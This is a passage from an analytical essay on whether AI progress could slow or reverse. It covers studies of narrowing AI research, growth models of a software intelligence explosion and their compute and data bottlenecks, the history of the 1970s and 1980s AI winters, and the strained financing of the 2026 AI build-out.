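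That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody knows when the next breakthrough is due. Even if it came late, the ability of the best systems would level off, as in Kurzweil's theory, rather than fall. A shortage of ideas could make investment collapse if investors had counted on continued progress, but the study doesn't include that step.

### Other evidence on narrowing and renewal

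Several other teams have found narrowing, but they disagree about when it began. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers and found that computer-science papers have grown steadily more alike since 2015, though the trend has slowed slightly since 2021. This fits a long-term convergence on deep learning better than a sudden break in 2017.

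*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) finds an earlier turning point. Inequality between 150 AI topics fell until about 2012, then rose until at least 2021, when the data end.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, date the change to 2021. They compared papers in eight fields, including machine learning, with a sample of recent work that they kept the same size each year so that the growth of the literature wouldn't affect the results. The share of text that closely resembled earlier papers rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. They suspect that writing with language models contributed, and warn that similar text doesn't necessarily mean fewer new ideas. But passages expressing the same idea as an earlier paper also became more common, rising from about 26 matches a year to 139.

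There is also evidence of renewal. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Papers on language models rose from fewer than 340 a year until 2022 to 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from almost none before 2021 to about 2,100. The Transformer's success evidently did not prevent another major line of research from growing quickly.

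The number of papers at these conferences grew eightfold between 2017 and 2025, so a topic whose share halved would still have had four times as many papers. Whether that counts as decline depends on what keeps an idea available. If keeping an idea available takes a certain number of experts, a falling share may be harmless.

However, *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found fewer papers on several classical machine-learning topics in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021. It lists graph learning among the declining topics, while Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in graph neural networks, so results for a topic can depend on how researchers define it.

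*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most optimistic study, concludes that AI research is broadening. Among 13,388 popular papers from May 2023 to April 2026, new topics kept appearing, and the variety of topics each month stayed roughly equivalent to 240 equally common ones. But the sample included only papers recommended by users of one website, and a language model wrote the topic labels, sometimes giving one topic two names. The monthly number of papers also more than tripled at its peak, which would normally bring in more labels. The study is therefore better evidence against a sharp narrowing since 2023 than for a broadening.

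### Does AI widen or narrow the search?

AI can make individual papers more original while making research as a whole less varied. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tend to combine existing knowledge in more novel ways. But *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) found that AI-assisted papers in the natural sciences, as a group, cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. It attributes this mainly to AI drawing researchers towards topics with plenty of data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas may each look new compared with the existing literature and still follow a handful of templates.

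Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested this with 219,655 ideas from AI research agents. The agents started from sets of five papers and in most versions could search for more. Their ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did. About 90% of the ideas added a new method, but only 10.5% added a new question. GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the test, produced the least varied ideas of the five models.

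However, Tang and Yang compared equal numbers of human and AI ideas. AI can produce far more ideas, so it might cover a wider range in total even if its ideas are less spread out on average.

Developers can also train models to produce more varied ideas. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), training a small model to explore unfamiliar directions increased its range from the equivalent of 5.2 to 6.6 out of seven types of research. Cheap AI agents could also revisit methods that human researchers have little career incentive to revive. This would help restore variety only if the agents' developers rewarded such exploration and people or other AI systems followed up the results.

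## Why do most models of self-improving AI slow down and not collapse?

The stock of active ideas that Lu and colleagues counted can shrink, because researchers abandon methods that go out of fashion. In the standard models of self-improving AI, by contrast, research raises the quality of AI software and nothing lowers it, so weak feedback slows progress without reversing it.

Most of these models describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops that could cause an intelligence explosion, including the software loop. The software loop gets the most attention because it could be the fastest, since it doesn't require building factories first.

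### Feedback against diminishing returns

The usual equation, which Ord traces to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, is

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of the software, L is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is always slower than exponential.

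AI that does research changes this, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If an improvement halves the computing power each researcher needs, the chips can run twice as many. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes the growth law of the first section with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, so that the ratio λ/β is above 1, and slows down if λ is smaller. This ratio is the return to research, the number of times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles.

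Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two forces with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the model reaches a singularity after eight months.

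The next table applies the same logic to different returns, with a first doubling that takes one month.

| Return to research | Next three doublings, in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 4, 8 | Growth slows |
| 0.7 | 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 | Growth slows |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 | Singularity after about 9 months |
| 3 | 0.63, 0.40, 0.25 | Singularity after about 2.7 months |

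Software can still improve a lot during a slowdown in this model. With a return of 0.7, it improves about 30-fold in slightly under a year. Even an explosion eventually levels off. Eth and Davidson expect the return to drop to zero as software approaches the best that a fixed set of chips can run, although they see no reason why that limit should be only slightly above the first AI systems that can do all AI research.

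### Is the return above one?

Eth and Davidson's best guess was a return of 1 to 4. It rests partly on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, adjusted upwards for improvements that the estimate leaves out, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities. But these figures come from years in which researchers also had more chips every year, which may explain some of the progress. Forethought's report lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for fixed hardware.

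Later work has stayed close to that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with several published ones, including Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 successor to the Eth and Davidson report, a study by Ege Erdil and colleagues of several kinds of software, and two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Central value | Range | Evidence |
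|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the computing power needed to run language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it.

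Tadepalli also objects that the standard equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

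An explosion needs fast progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit overall progress. With Tadepalli's baseline settings, automating half of all research tasks can raise output at most about sixfold, however cheap AI labour becomes, while automating nine tenths can raise it about 370-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

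The return on capability is 3.45 and the return on efficiency is 1.07. The second figure reflects that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are too uncertain to estimate that probability. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. In the 51% without an explosion, the growth rate of software eventually stops accelerating, but the software never gets worse.

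In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up AI research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By their rough calculation, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's public models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

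Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true effect may be even weaker. They also think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So an acceleration could begin later even if none is under way now.

Some researchers expect AI to help with some parts of AI development more than others, which would cause growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost 1, and that AI can make only the first cheaper. Even if the cost of the first drops to zero, the total only halves. Progress is fast while the first process is still a large share of the total cost, then stalls until someone improves the second. Progress alternates between bottlenecks and breakthroughs, as in the stacked S-curves of the first section, but never reverses.

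### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips for testing ideas as well as for thinking them up. If AI labour becomes abundant while the number of chips stays fixed, research may have to wait for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power, which economists describe with the formula

output = (½ × labour^p + ½ × compute^p)^(1/p)

The two halves give labour and compute equal weight, and p measures how easily one replaces the other. When compute stays at 1 and p is negative, adding labour shrinks the first term towards zero, and output approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/p). The elasticity of substitution, which most studies report, equals 1/(1 − p).

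| p | Elasticity | Output if labour is 10 | Labour 100 | Labour 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 0.61 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 35 | About 3,200 | No ceiling |

Small differences in p therefore have large effects on output. When p is −1, a hundred times as much labour only about doubles output, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. When p is −0.25, output can rise by a factor of up to 16, but 10,000 times as much labour raises it only 11-fold.

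The ceiling applies to research output per year, so software keeps improving after research reaches it. Improvement slows, though, because ideas keep getting harder to find while output no longer rises. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could cause one. They consider this fairly implausible.

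Whitfill and Wu also made what appears to be the only direct estimate of the elasticity at leading AI companies. They used data on staff numbers, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two contradictory answers. In the first calculation, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58, or easy substitution. The second calculation counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest model. These became more expensive as the models grew, yet companies spent a rising share of their budgets on them, as if they had no alternative. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero, the value at which extra labour would add nothing.

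Whether self-improving AI slows down depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Eth and Davidson doubt that they do, because better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Whitfill and Wu in effect answer the first point by arguing that better software does not increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, since it makes the chips used for research and those used for the main training run more productive by the same proportion. Learning from small experiments would remove the bottleneck only if AI kept getting better at it, because a one-time improvement would only raise the limit on progress.

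The data cannot settle the matter, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A later Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that experiments used about nine times as much computing power as final training runs. An incorrect ratio could bias the result if the true ratio changed over time, especially in the second calculation, but not if it stayed constant.

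Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power they give research teams, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips. Tadepalli's estimates do not help here because the model behind them counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those the researchers need for experiments and training.

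### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A fixed stock of chips may also limit which discoveries are useful. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, gives two examples of breakthroughs that help only at large scale: the Transformer and "mixture of experts", a design in which each input activates only part of a model. An AI researcher with little computing power for experiments might test such a method, see no benefit and discard it.

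Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that this pattern is common. Better methods cut the computing power needed for the main phase of training by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models, but by about 2.5 for the largest. In an extreme case, the ability of a new AI system would be

ability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is again the quality of the software, and T is the computing power for training. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 changes nothing. If T then rises to 20, ability jumps to 400, because the software has already improved. A shortage of chips would thus hold ability flat until more chips arrived, and ability would then jump.

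Another explanation for the evidence is that researchers look for methods that suit the chips they expect to have. While computing power was growing several-fold a year, they had little reason to perfect techniques for small models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might find more such techniques. Forethought is more cautious, noting in its report that each new scale of hardware may have offered its own easy discoveries, and that returns could diminish faster once hardware stops scaling up.

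### Data

Training also requires data, and the researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Some of these gains happen only once, such as those from removing duplicated and low-quality text from the training data. Other data is easier to expand. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its score, and AI systems could help design new tasks.

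A lack of data may not stop an explosion. Ho and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data, and Davidson has argued that an explosion could continue despite data bottlenecks. Neither point applies much to skills that are hard to score. Ord points out that performance on those skills may level off even with unlimited computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI might rapidly get better at mathematics, programming and improving its own algorithms, but only gradually at other tasks. A trained model keeps its abilities when new data is scarce, so a shortage of data again leads at worst to a plateau.

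### Training time and Ord's theorem

The last bottleneck is training time. Training a leading AI model can take months, and its successor can't benefit from it until training is finished. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If software became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could use a factor of 3 to shorten training and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. Repeating this would make each training run shorter than the one before.

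Ord works out exactly how much shorter the runs would have to get. He starts from the generation time, the time one round of AI improving AI takes, and proves that a model with separate generations has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- ability grows beyond every limit as the generations continue.

The first condition, that infinitely many generations finish in a finite time, is the harder one to meet. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but not fast enough. A million generations would take about 14 years, but infinitely many would take forever, so no amount of progress per generation could produce a singularity. If the times do shrink fast enough, even small and diminishing improvements can produce one, provided that their total has no limit.

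In the classic example, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because someone has to manufacture the new chips.

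| Time since the start | Speed without a minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 8 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | None | 512 |

The two histories are identical for almost four years. The minimum then turns accelerating growth into exponential growth, with speed rising 16-fold a year. That is extremely fast, but nothing becomes infinite or falls.

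Ord considers such a minimum very likely. Some rounds of improvement, such as rewriting the program that gives an AI model its instructions and tools, take seconds but affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. He therefore expects growth in any explosion to speed up as AI replaces slower human work, settle at a fast exponential rate when the generation time can shrink no further, and finally level off near some limit of the hardware, the algorithms or the data.

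### The sceptics also predict a slowdown

Critics of the intelligence explosion mostly argue that these bottlenecks will prevent it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and that growth eventually meets physical limits. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance.

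The standard model already includes the first of these points as β. Harder ideas rule out an explosion only if the difficulty rises faster than the supply of AI researchers, and current estimates don't settle whether it does. Physical limits eventually stop growth, but if they are far above present systems, a long acceleration could come first. The point about performance depends partly on the scale used to measure it, as in the first section's chess example. Ord shows that a logarithmic scale can make superexponential growth look slower but can never remove a singularity, because when a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. Slow gains on a rating scale are therefore weak evidence on their own. Thorstad's argument about slow steps is stronger, and Ord's minimum generation time is a precise version of it.

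More recently, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks AI research shows sharply diminishing returns, and that developers may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. He still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" compared with almost any other technology.

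Naam credits Cunningham and colleagues' model for a chart of the loop's strength, but their own figures put the loop much closer to the threshold than the chart does, at 9% a point against the required 15%. The difference probably comes from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers, spread over 16 points. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains come to only 2% to 4% a point, which would make the loop three to seven times too weak. These reports are all subjective and come from different people, so neither version deserves much confidence.

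Other evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. In a test of research decisions, an Anthropic model from April 2026 did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, although this measures how much the company uses AI, not how much it benefits. A METR note (2026) by two members of Cunningham's team lists reasons an acceleration might fizzle out and finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them. Naam himself says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

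The two sides disagree about whether progress will speed up, and by how much. Naam and Thorstad expect slower growth than Eth and Davidson do, but neither side gives a reason to expect AI to lose abilities it already has.

### What a fall would require

All these models assume that knowledge and chips are never lost once gained, though this assumption is rarely discussed. In the standard equation, the growth rate of knowledge, dA/dt, is positive as long as anyone is doing research. Chips appear as a fixed number, or as a stock that grows with spending and never wears out. Most of these equations also have only one changing quantity, which can't rise and then fall, so they would exclude a collapse even if knowledge and chips could be lost.

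The assumption is mostly reasonable for knowledge, since trained models and published methods need almost no upkeep. The main exception in this literature is a footnote where Whitfill and Wu say that algorithms may lose value as models grow, because what worked for GPT-2 might not suit GPT-4. They suggest adding a term for this loss but leave it out of their model. Even with such a term, an algorithm that worked for GPT-2 would still work on a model of that size.

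For chips, the simplest thing to add to a model is wear. Suppose a fifth of a company's chips fail or become too expensive to run each year, and the company buys no replacements. If its software becomes 2.5 times as efficient in a year, as in Tadepalli's baseline, its effective compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) still doubles. Effective compute falls only if efficiency improves by less than 25% a year. Software progress would probably slow as fewer chips were available for experiments, so effective compute could fall later, but wear alone would not make it fall quickly.

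Wear becomes more dangerous if companies buy chips out of revenue. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which make AI better. In their version, the loop can only speed up growth. If chips also wore out, it could run backwards, with lower revenue buying fewer chips and so reducing revenue further, much like a city below its threshold in the third section. Because AI companies rely heavily on outside money, the supply of chips also depends on investors' confidence.

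In the scale-dependent formula from earlier in this section, if A is 10 and a loss of chips cuts T from 10 to 5, the ability of a newly trained system drops from 100 to 25. Halving the computing power therefore reduces ability by three quarters. But the system trained before the drop would still exist, and its owner could keep using it if enough chips remained to run it.

That option to keep the old system also limits the damage from failed training runs. Suppose seven out of ten runs produce a model 50% better than the last, and the other three produce one 30% worse. A company that had to adopt every new model would see its ability rise and fall, but one that can keep the better of the two never loses ability, and each failure wastes only time and money. Failures would cause a fall only if they were expensive enough to threaten the company's finances, or so hard to detect that it replaced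 a good model with a bad one.

Finally, people may withdraw AI systems or prevent companies from building them. Withdrawal immediately lowers the AI ability available to people. Blocking construction has a weaker effect because it doesn't reduce the existing stock of chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

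Eth and Davidson suggest that such reactions might come in waves. People could put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. In their account, this would keep growth close to exponential. A late reaction could overshoot, as in the delayed models of the second section, but as long as it affects only the speed of progress, AI would keep advancing, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly. AI capabilities would fall only if the barriers also forced people to switch off systems or chips already in use.

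## Could a bust make AI less capable, as well as less funded?

Governments and investors have cut AI funding before, which provides some evidence on whether AI also becomes less capable when funding falls. Histories of the field usually describe two AI winters, when funding and interest fell sharply after high expectations. The first supposedly ran from about 1974 to 1980, and the second began in the late 1980s.

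### The disputed winter of the 1970s

Early AI programs mostly searched through possible steps, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly as a problem gets bigger. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh recounts how researchers applied the new mathematics of computational complexity to their key problems and found that most were at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had forecast in 1960 that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in much less than 25 years.

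Several funders lost patience. American support for machine translation largely ended after a damning official report in 1966. In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, and his 1973 report was harsh. Haigh thinks the council wanted grounds for ending its support of one laboratory in Edinburgh. Congress also barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military use. DARPA, the defence research agency that paid for most American AI research, then moved money out of robotics, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

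It is unclear how far total funding fell. The National Research Council found that DARPA's payments to the three leading universities hardly shrank after the agency tightened its control in 1969, although it wanted more reports and more practical results. Meanwhile, interest in AI grew quickly. The main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year, during what was supposedly the worst of the AI winter. Its parent body, which covers all of computing, grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

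Haigh concludes that this winter never happened. In his view, the cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs that shaped the field's history. The membership figures make it hard to believe that research stopped, but they measure interest rather than money, so funding may still have fallen.

The technology that brought investors back also dates from these years. Between 1972 and 1980, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections. It became a model for expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. Fear of foreign competition also helped revive funding. After Japan announced a national project to build intelligent computers, DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme, committing $1 billion over ten years.

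### The winter that did happen

The best-known expert system, XCON, checked and completed customers' orders for the computer maker DEC. The company said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But such systems needed constant upkeep. XCON had more than 6,200 rules, and its maintainers expected to change about half of them every year, according to a 1988 analysis cited in KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Few other companies could afford a staff that size.

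DARPA's self-driving vehicle was limited instead by its vision system. The vehicle drove a kilometre of straight road at walking pace in May 1985, but the engineers then found that the vision system worked differently from one day to the next. Shadows, mud on the tarmac and low sun glinting off pebbles all interfered with it, according to *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme by Roland with Philip Shiman (2002). DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987.

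Makers of specialised AI hardware suffered most visibly. Companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers. They lost customers to cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo, and defence firms cut their spending on Symbolics machines, as the Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics to Lease Space in Chatsworth to Rockwell* reported in 1988. *Symbolics, Inc*, a case study by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, gives the company's revenue. The DARPA figures below come from Roland and Shiman, as cited by KubeDojo, and the last two rows come from the National Research Council.

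| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics' product revenue | $101.6 million (1986) | $55.6 million (1988) | −45% |
| Symbolics' service revenue | $12.6 million (1986) | $25.5 million (1988) | +102% |
| AI and robotics budget of DARPA's computing office | About $47 million (1987) | Under $31 million (1989) | At least −34% |
| All US federal funding for AI research | $252 million (1986) | $274 million (1988) | +9% |
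| AI-related US patents per year | About 100 (1985) | Over 900 (1996) | Ninefold |

The federal total covers much more than the one DARPA office, and the series ends in 1988, before most of the cuts. Changes in patent rules exaggerate the growth in patents. Even so, the measures clearly didn't fall together. The collapse in sales of Lisp machines is particularly poor evidence of a collapse in AI, because many customers switched to cheaper computers that could run much of the same software.

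Speech recognition provides the clearest record of AI's abilities during the winter, and its best systems improved throughout. In the late 1970s, James and Janet Baker wrote a program at IBM that had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and took about an hour to decode one sentence. Their own company, Dragon Systems, demonstrated a program with an 8,000-word vocabulary in 1988, although speakers had to pause between words. By 1990 the company could demonstrate recognition of continuous speech with 5,000 words, and in 1997 it sold a product that handled 23,000. DARPA funded some of this work and increased its support for speech research while cutting funding for expert systems. Better desktop computers also helped.

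Expert systems are the closest to an exception, because an AI system can become less useful without upkeep if its task keeps changing. If half of XCON's rules needed changing each year, a year without maintenance could leave up to half of them out of date. The program would still run, but it would make more and more mistakes about DEC's current products. A modern language model has a milder form of this problem, since its knowledge of recent events goes out of date but it can still prove theorems as well as before.

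Haigh calls the slump after the 1980s boom a two-decade winter. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books had fallen to less than a third of their peak frequency. Interest then recovered because of deep learning, which researchers had been developing since the 1980s under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ideas. If so, a bust can restore some of the variety that, in Lu and colleagues' account, breakthroughs remove.

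### How much two winters can show

Two episodes, one of them disputed, are too few to establish a cycle. Their causes also differed. Changes in government policy caused much of the damage in the 1970s, whereas in the 1980s customers discovered how much the product cost to maintain. Recovery took less than a decade after the first episode and about two decades after the second. The pattern wasn't worldwide either, since funding and publications in South Korea rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

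The AI winters show that AI can keep improving after some of its main funders withdraw, but it is less certain that this would happen again. In the 1980s, other industries paid for the faster computers that AI researchers came to rely on, and a few people with a workstation could make real progress. Today AI companies are among the main buyers of the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes a large data centre. A bust now could therefore leave researchers with less hardware as well as less money.

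### The boom in late 2026

Four large American technology companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them, according to *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026). In *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026), the commentator Michael Parekh puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of American GDP, compared with peaks of 2.2% for the railways and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms. His figure must include more than the four companies' planned 2026 spending, which is less than 2.5% of an economy of over $30 trillion.

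Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) argues that revenue is growing fast but may not grow fast enough to repay the debt. Its main example is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which first sold shares to the public in November. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, and ended its first day of trading with a value of about $1.76 trillion. It had just reported a net loss of $104 billion for nine months. Because a net loss can include accounting charges that use no cash, this figure doesn't show how soon Anthropic would run out of money. The sale shows that investors were still willing to finance large losses.

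Lenders have become more cautious. Parekh reports that debt issued by AI companies worldwide fell by 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays 7% interest on most of its existing debt, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Share prices have already crashed in China, where an index of technology companies fell by about 40% between the middle of the year and late October. Sterling describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity, much like the invented example in the first section.

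These figures show that credit has tightened, most of all for weaker borrowers. They don't yet show a fall in construction, because companies can build with money they earned or borrowed earlier. Debt issuance also varies a lot from month to month, so three months of data are not enough to establish a lasting collapse.

Forecasters disagree about what comes next. Minevich (2026) declares the gold rush over in its old form in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*. The Irish Times expects more damage the longer the investment surge lasts (*Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?*, 2026), which is consistent with the Bank for International Settlements' model of the AI investment race. Parekh expects companies to complete the build-out, but more slowly and with more careful financing. Wall Street opinion was split in October, and one person quoted in *'How many canaries have we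 killed in the coal mine?'* (Ma, 2026) could not tell whether the breaking point had arrived or was another quarter or half a percentage point away.

A bust is a serious possibility, but nobody has good grounds for predicting when it would happen. Forecasts of a bust are far more about profits than technology. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) treats AI's power to transform the economy as agreed and its commercial use as the open question. METR's evaluations, published after the credit squeeze began, still showed rapid gains in ability. But developers had trained the models METR tested on chips they already had, so any effect of the squeeze would appear later.

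### From lost credit to fewer experiments

A bust would probably begin with the companies that depend most on borrowing. If their interest rate rose from 7% to 15%, the annual interest on a billion-dollar loan would rise from $70 million to $150 million. Some planned data centres would no longer pay for themselves, so their developers would cancel them and order fewer chips.

Data centres already in operation would mostly keep running, even if their owners went bankrupt. For example, a data centre might cost $10 billion to build, earn $2 billion a year and cost $1 billion a year to run. If its owner has to refinance the whole building cost at 15%, interest comes to $1.5 billion and the business loses $500 million a year. If its creditors then take it over and sell it for $4 billion, the new owner pays $600 million a year in interest at the same rate and makes $400 million, before allowing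 for wear. The first owner has lost everything, but the data centre would keep running unless its revenue fell below the $1 billion running cost.

After that, the stock of chips would slowly age. Suppose companies buy no chips and retire a fifth of their stock each year, leaving 64% after two years. If software efficiency doubles every year, effective compute would still be 0.64 × 4, or 2.56 times its starting level.

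This calculation assumes that software progress doesn't depend on chips, although researchers need chips to test new methods. A more pessimistic assumption is that progress is proportional to the number of chips that remain. With 80% of the chips, a year of research then yields 80% of a doubling, a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. The next table compares the two assumptions.

| Years without new chips | Chips left | Effective compute if efficiency doubles yearly | Effective compute if progress is proportional to chips |
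|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 64% | 2.56 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 41% | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 26% | 17 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 110 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 4% | 1,150 | 1.0 |

The two columns hardly differ for the first two years. In the right-hand column, effective compute peaks after about six years and returns to its starting level after 15. It then keeps falling, because shrinking research can improve efficiency at most 32-fold in total.

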